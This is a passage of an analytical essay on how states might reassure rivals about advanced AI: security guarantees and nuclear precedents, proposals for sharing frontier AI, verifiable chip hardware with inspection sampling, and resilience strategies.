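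| Response | Cost | Highest p at which the state holds back | Highest p if the leader has only a 30% chance of gaining the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open attack | 60 | 60% | Any |
| Sabotage | 20 | 20% | 67% |
| More weapons | 3 | 3% | 10% |

A state that saw a 10 per cent risk of betrayal would not attack or sabotage the leader, but it would buy more weapons if it were sure that the leader would gain the advantage. Promises may therefore prevent a war without preventing an arms build-up, because a state loses much less by arming than by fighting. More weapons would rarely give full protection, so states would probably arm only at a higher risk of betrayal than the table suggests. States are also easier to reassure if they doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, which is Patell and Guest's main reason for optimism.

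Ukraine shows how an assurance can fail. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and by mid-1996 Ukraine had sent the warheads to Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and the sanctions and damage to its reputation that followed did not prevent it from launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. Boris Yeltsin had signed the memorandum and Vladimir Putin broke it, so Ukraine faced a change of intentions as well as a weak promise.

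### Promises of protection

A promise of American restraint would mainly reassure China and Russia, the states most worried that American AI could one day threaten their nuclear deterrents. Poland and South Korea worry more about their neighbours, so they need a promise that the United States will defend them.

Such promises have a mixed record of preventing proliferation. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa. Four of them (Britain, France, China and North Korea) had a defence treaty with a nuclear-armed state when they first tested a bomb. China had fallen out with its Soviet ally by then, and Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk New York to save Paris. But 32 countries without nuclear weapons are now under American nuclear protection, and several of them could build their own.

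In 2014, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber tested the effect of security guarantees with statistical models that estimate a country's chance of starting a nuclear programme in a given year. They found that countries with a nuclear-armed protector were significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Poor Toulabi used a similar model and found no clear difference. The United States may give its firmest guarantees to the countries it most suspects of wanting nuclear weapons, which would make the guarantees look less effective than they are.

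South Korea provides better evidence because its protection changed over time. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 troops, roughly a third of the American force there, and President Park Chung-hee soon began a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1976 he gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could have supplied plutonium, after the United States threatened to reduce its support. Losing some protection seems to have made South Korea want a bomb, but stopping the programme took threats as well as protection. Gene Gerzhoy argued in a 2015 study that West Germany also gave up its nuclear ambitions partly because the United States threatened to abandon it.

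The form of the promise also seems to matter. In a 2014 study of the years 1950 to 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser found that countries with a formal defence pact with a nuclear-armed state were less likely to face violent military disputes. Hosting that state's nuclear weapons brought no measurable further benefit. This fits Patell and Guest's view that tying hands can work where sunk costs do not, although the study was about deterring attackers, not reassuring rivals.

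A promise of protection would help a middle power that feared a neighbour's AI-equipped army, but it would not restore a German company's access to an American model.

### The nuclear exchange

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, offers civilian technology as well as disarmament to members that promise not to build nuclear weapons. It recognises their "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and requires members that have the technology to help the others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections, also helps poorer countries with radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control.

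Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members, but most members have kept their promise not to build such weapons. It is hard to tell whether the treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology did much to persuade them, since many did not want a bomb anyway.

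Civilian nuclear help may even have spread nuclear weapons. In a 2009 study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. However, a government that already wanted a bomb might have sought civilian help as a cover. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He argued that these programmes attract foreign attention and, because they often rely on imported fuel and equipment, make countries more vulnerable to sanctions.

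Members complain that the exchange is unequal. The recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons, and exporters rarely sell enrichment or reprocessing plants. Only about 30 countries operate nuclear power reactors, so most members have gained little from the promise of nuclear energy. The IAEA's main fund for technical help depends on voluntary contributions and amounts to less than €100 million a year.

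Suppliers can also withdraw their help. In the 1970s Iran, then ruled by the shah, bought a stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent about $1 billion for its plant. The arrangement collapsed after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials have since given this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Their complaint had a real basis, though it also suited a government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

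The IAEA set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan to reassure states that fear losing their supply of reactor fuel. The bank received its low-enriched uranium in 2019 and can hold 90 tonnes, enough to fill the core of a typical large reactor. A member that meets its safeguards obligations can buy from the bank if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons.

### Sharing frontier AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar exchange for AI. Its Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that built or obtained advanced AI and gave countries access to it. The paper suggests, more tentatively, that access could encourage states to accept international rules on AI. Several of its 11 contributors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be likely suppliers.

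Precedents for an AI collaborative include the nuclear fuel bank, Gavi, a partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946. The Authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities worldwide. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A disadvantaged state might reject an AI collaborative for the same reason if the leading state kept its best models to itself while everyone else accepted limits.

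One objection to sharing AI is that it spreads dangerous abilities. A model that helps researchers design medicines may also help someone design a chemical weapon. The Collaborative could keep the model's weights on its own computers and let users send requests, so that it could block dangerous ones. But whoever controlled those computers could also cut off a whole country, as the United States did in June 2026. Giving countries the weights would prevent this, but nobody could then take the model back from a government that misused it.

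Withholding access would also work only for a while, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. A supplier that refuses to share a model gains time to prepare defences.

An AI version of the fuel bank could store copies of a model in several countries and release them if the supplier broke its promise. Stored uranium stays usable for years, but a stored model would soon fall behind the newest models. The bank would need regular updates and enough chips to run the model, and the supplier could stop providing both. The bank would therefore give a country time to find an alternative, but it wouldn't provide permanent access to the best AI.

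Later plans divide the benefits in other ways. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and stop other countries from undercutting their safety rules. In 2025 Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI distinguished between sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the money those systems earn. Sharing money does not directly spread dangerous abilities, but a donor can stop paying as easily as a company can cut off access to its AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries.

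Sharing access would help small and poor states most, which mainly want a reliable supplier. Many would also need electricity, internet connections and training, and Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would do much for their development. Middle powers such as Canada and Germany would benefit if the agreement made it harder to cut them off, for example by giving several governments a say. China and Russia would gain little reassurance. The United States would be very unlikely to give them the models they fear, and they could not use a medical research model to find out whether American forces had a better way to locate their submarines.

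### Chips that prove what they have done

To reassure a rival, a state might have to let the rival check how the state uses its AI. In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a way to build such checks into AI chips. A second processor would monitor the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed agreed rules, or stop the chip from breaking them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

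Aarne and Petrie list protecting the balance of power among the possible uses. The United States and China could, for instance, agree to limit the computing power that either puts into a single training run. Their chips would block any run above the limit, and each government could check the other's chips without seeing its models. This might stop one side from suddenly moving far ahead.

Protecting another state's nuclear deterrent would be harder. A chip can count calculations, but it cannot easily detect whether a program that picks out faint sounds in the ocean will be used to track whales or submarines. The rule might have to apply to a model's behaviour instead, for example by allowing chips to run only models that had passed tests for refusing to help attack nuclear command networks. A state could still use general AI research to design better sensors, so its rivals would still have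 to use satellites and spies to watch for new sensors and interceptors.

Both sides would also have to trust the device. Many people suspect that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, so China would have good reason to fear a hidden flaw in an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor and that the device would lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the extra cost from about 5 per cent of the chip's price to about 10 per cent. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps made by putting one enclosure inside another. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device, provided the blocs did not secretly cooperate.

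Inspectors would have to watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices. If they test a share s of the devices, the chance that they pick at least one of n tampered devices is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If they test one device in a thousand, that chance is 63 per cent when 1,000 devices have been tampered with, over 99 per cent when 5,000 have, and only 0.1 per cent when one has. Sampling could help to catch a state preparing a large forbidden training run, but it would be unlikely to catch a state that needed only one tampered device to copy a model out of the system.

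Some parts of the system already exist. Companies make security chips and tamper-resistant casings, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan publish security designs that anyone can examine. But most of these products are made for commercial use, where attackers are less capable than a hostile government. There is no internationally trusted enclosure, no inspected production line for these devices and no international body to run the system. Governments would also have to register or retire the powerful chips that companies have already installed without such devices. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, while Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

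RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to examine when verification would keep two rivals from racing to AGI. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. In each later period, until AGI arrives, it can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying. The study therefore recommends domestic chip registers, licences and audits as a basis for international agreements.

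It also finds that verification becomes less effective as AGI approaches, because a cheater can be punished for less time before AGI arrives. Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating, its rival discovers this after a year, and the cheater then loses 1 a year until AGI arrives. With eight years left, the cheater would lose 7 and so would do better to comply, but with three years left it would lose only 2 and would come out ahead. To deter cheating at that stage, the punishment would have to continue after AGI arrived, for example by denying the cheater a promised share of AGI's benefits.

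Verification would reassure China most, because China has the most to fear from a sudden American lead and has enough chips to offer the United States matching limits. Russia could also use the evidence about American chips, but it has little computing power of its own to limit in exchange. A middle power might learn that neither superpower was about to dominate the other, but it would be no closer to having frontier AI itself.

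### Resilience without an agreement

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race, and it does not depend on rivals trusting each other. They want the United States to build a more resilient AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, so that an attack would achieve less whoever was ahead. They draw inspiration from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

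In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the strategy, Mueller argues that treating AI as a winner-take-all race distracts from keeping the race stable. Frelinger adds that countries become unpredictable when they act on expectations about the future, because these are easy to misunderstand. If he is right, governments may need protection from attacks based on a misunderstanding, which promises and chip inspections cannot rule out.

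The United States could start on this strategy at once, without foreign consent or a new kind of chip. But it would mostly reassure the United States. If China feared American AI, making American data centres harder to attack would not make China feel safer, and it might see defences against its AI-enabled weapons as preparation for an American attack. Russia reacted similarly to American missile defences.

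To deal with this, Mazarr would supplement the resilience and no-attack promises he recommends with openness about intentions and restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States and China could also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. These additions again raise the problem of making promises believable, but resilience would limit the damage if one side broke them.

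Disadvantaged states could also make themselves more resilient by keeping backups in several countries and making sure that essential services can run on older or open-weight models. This would suit middle powers that fear cyberattacks or another cut-off, particularly if the leader shared its defensive tools, as Anthropic has done with Mythos Preview. For example, if a Polish hospital could manage without an American model for three months, the Polish government would have that long to negotiate.
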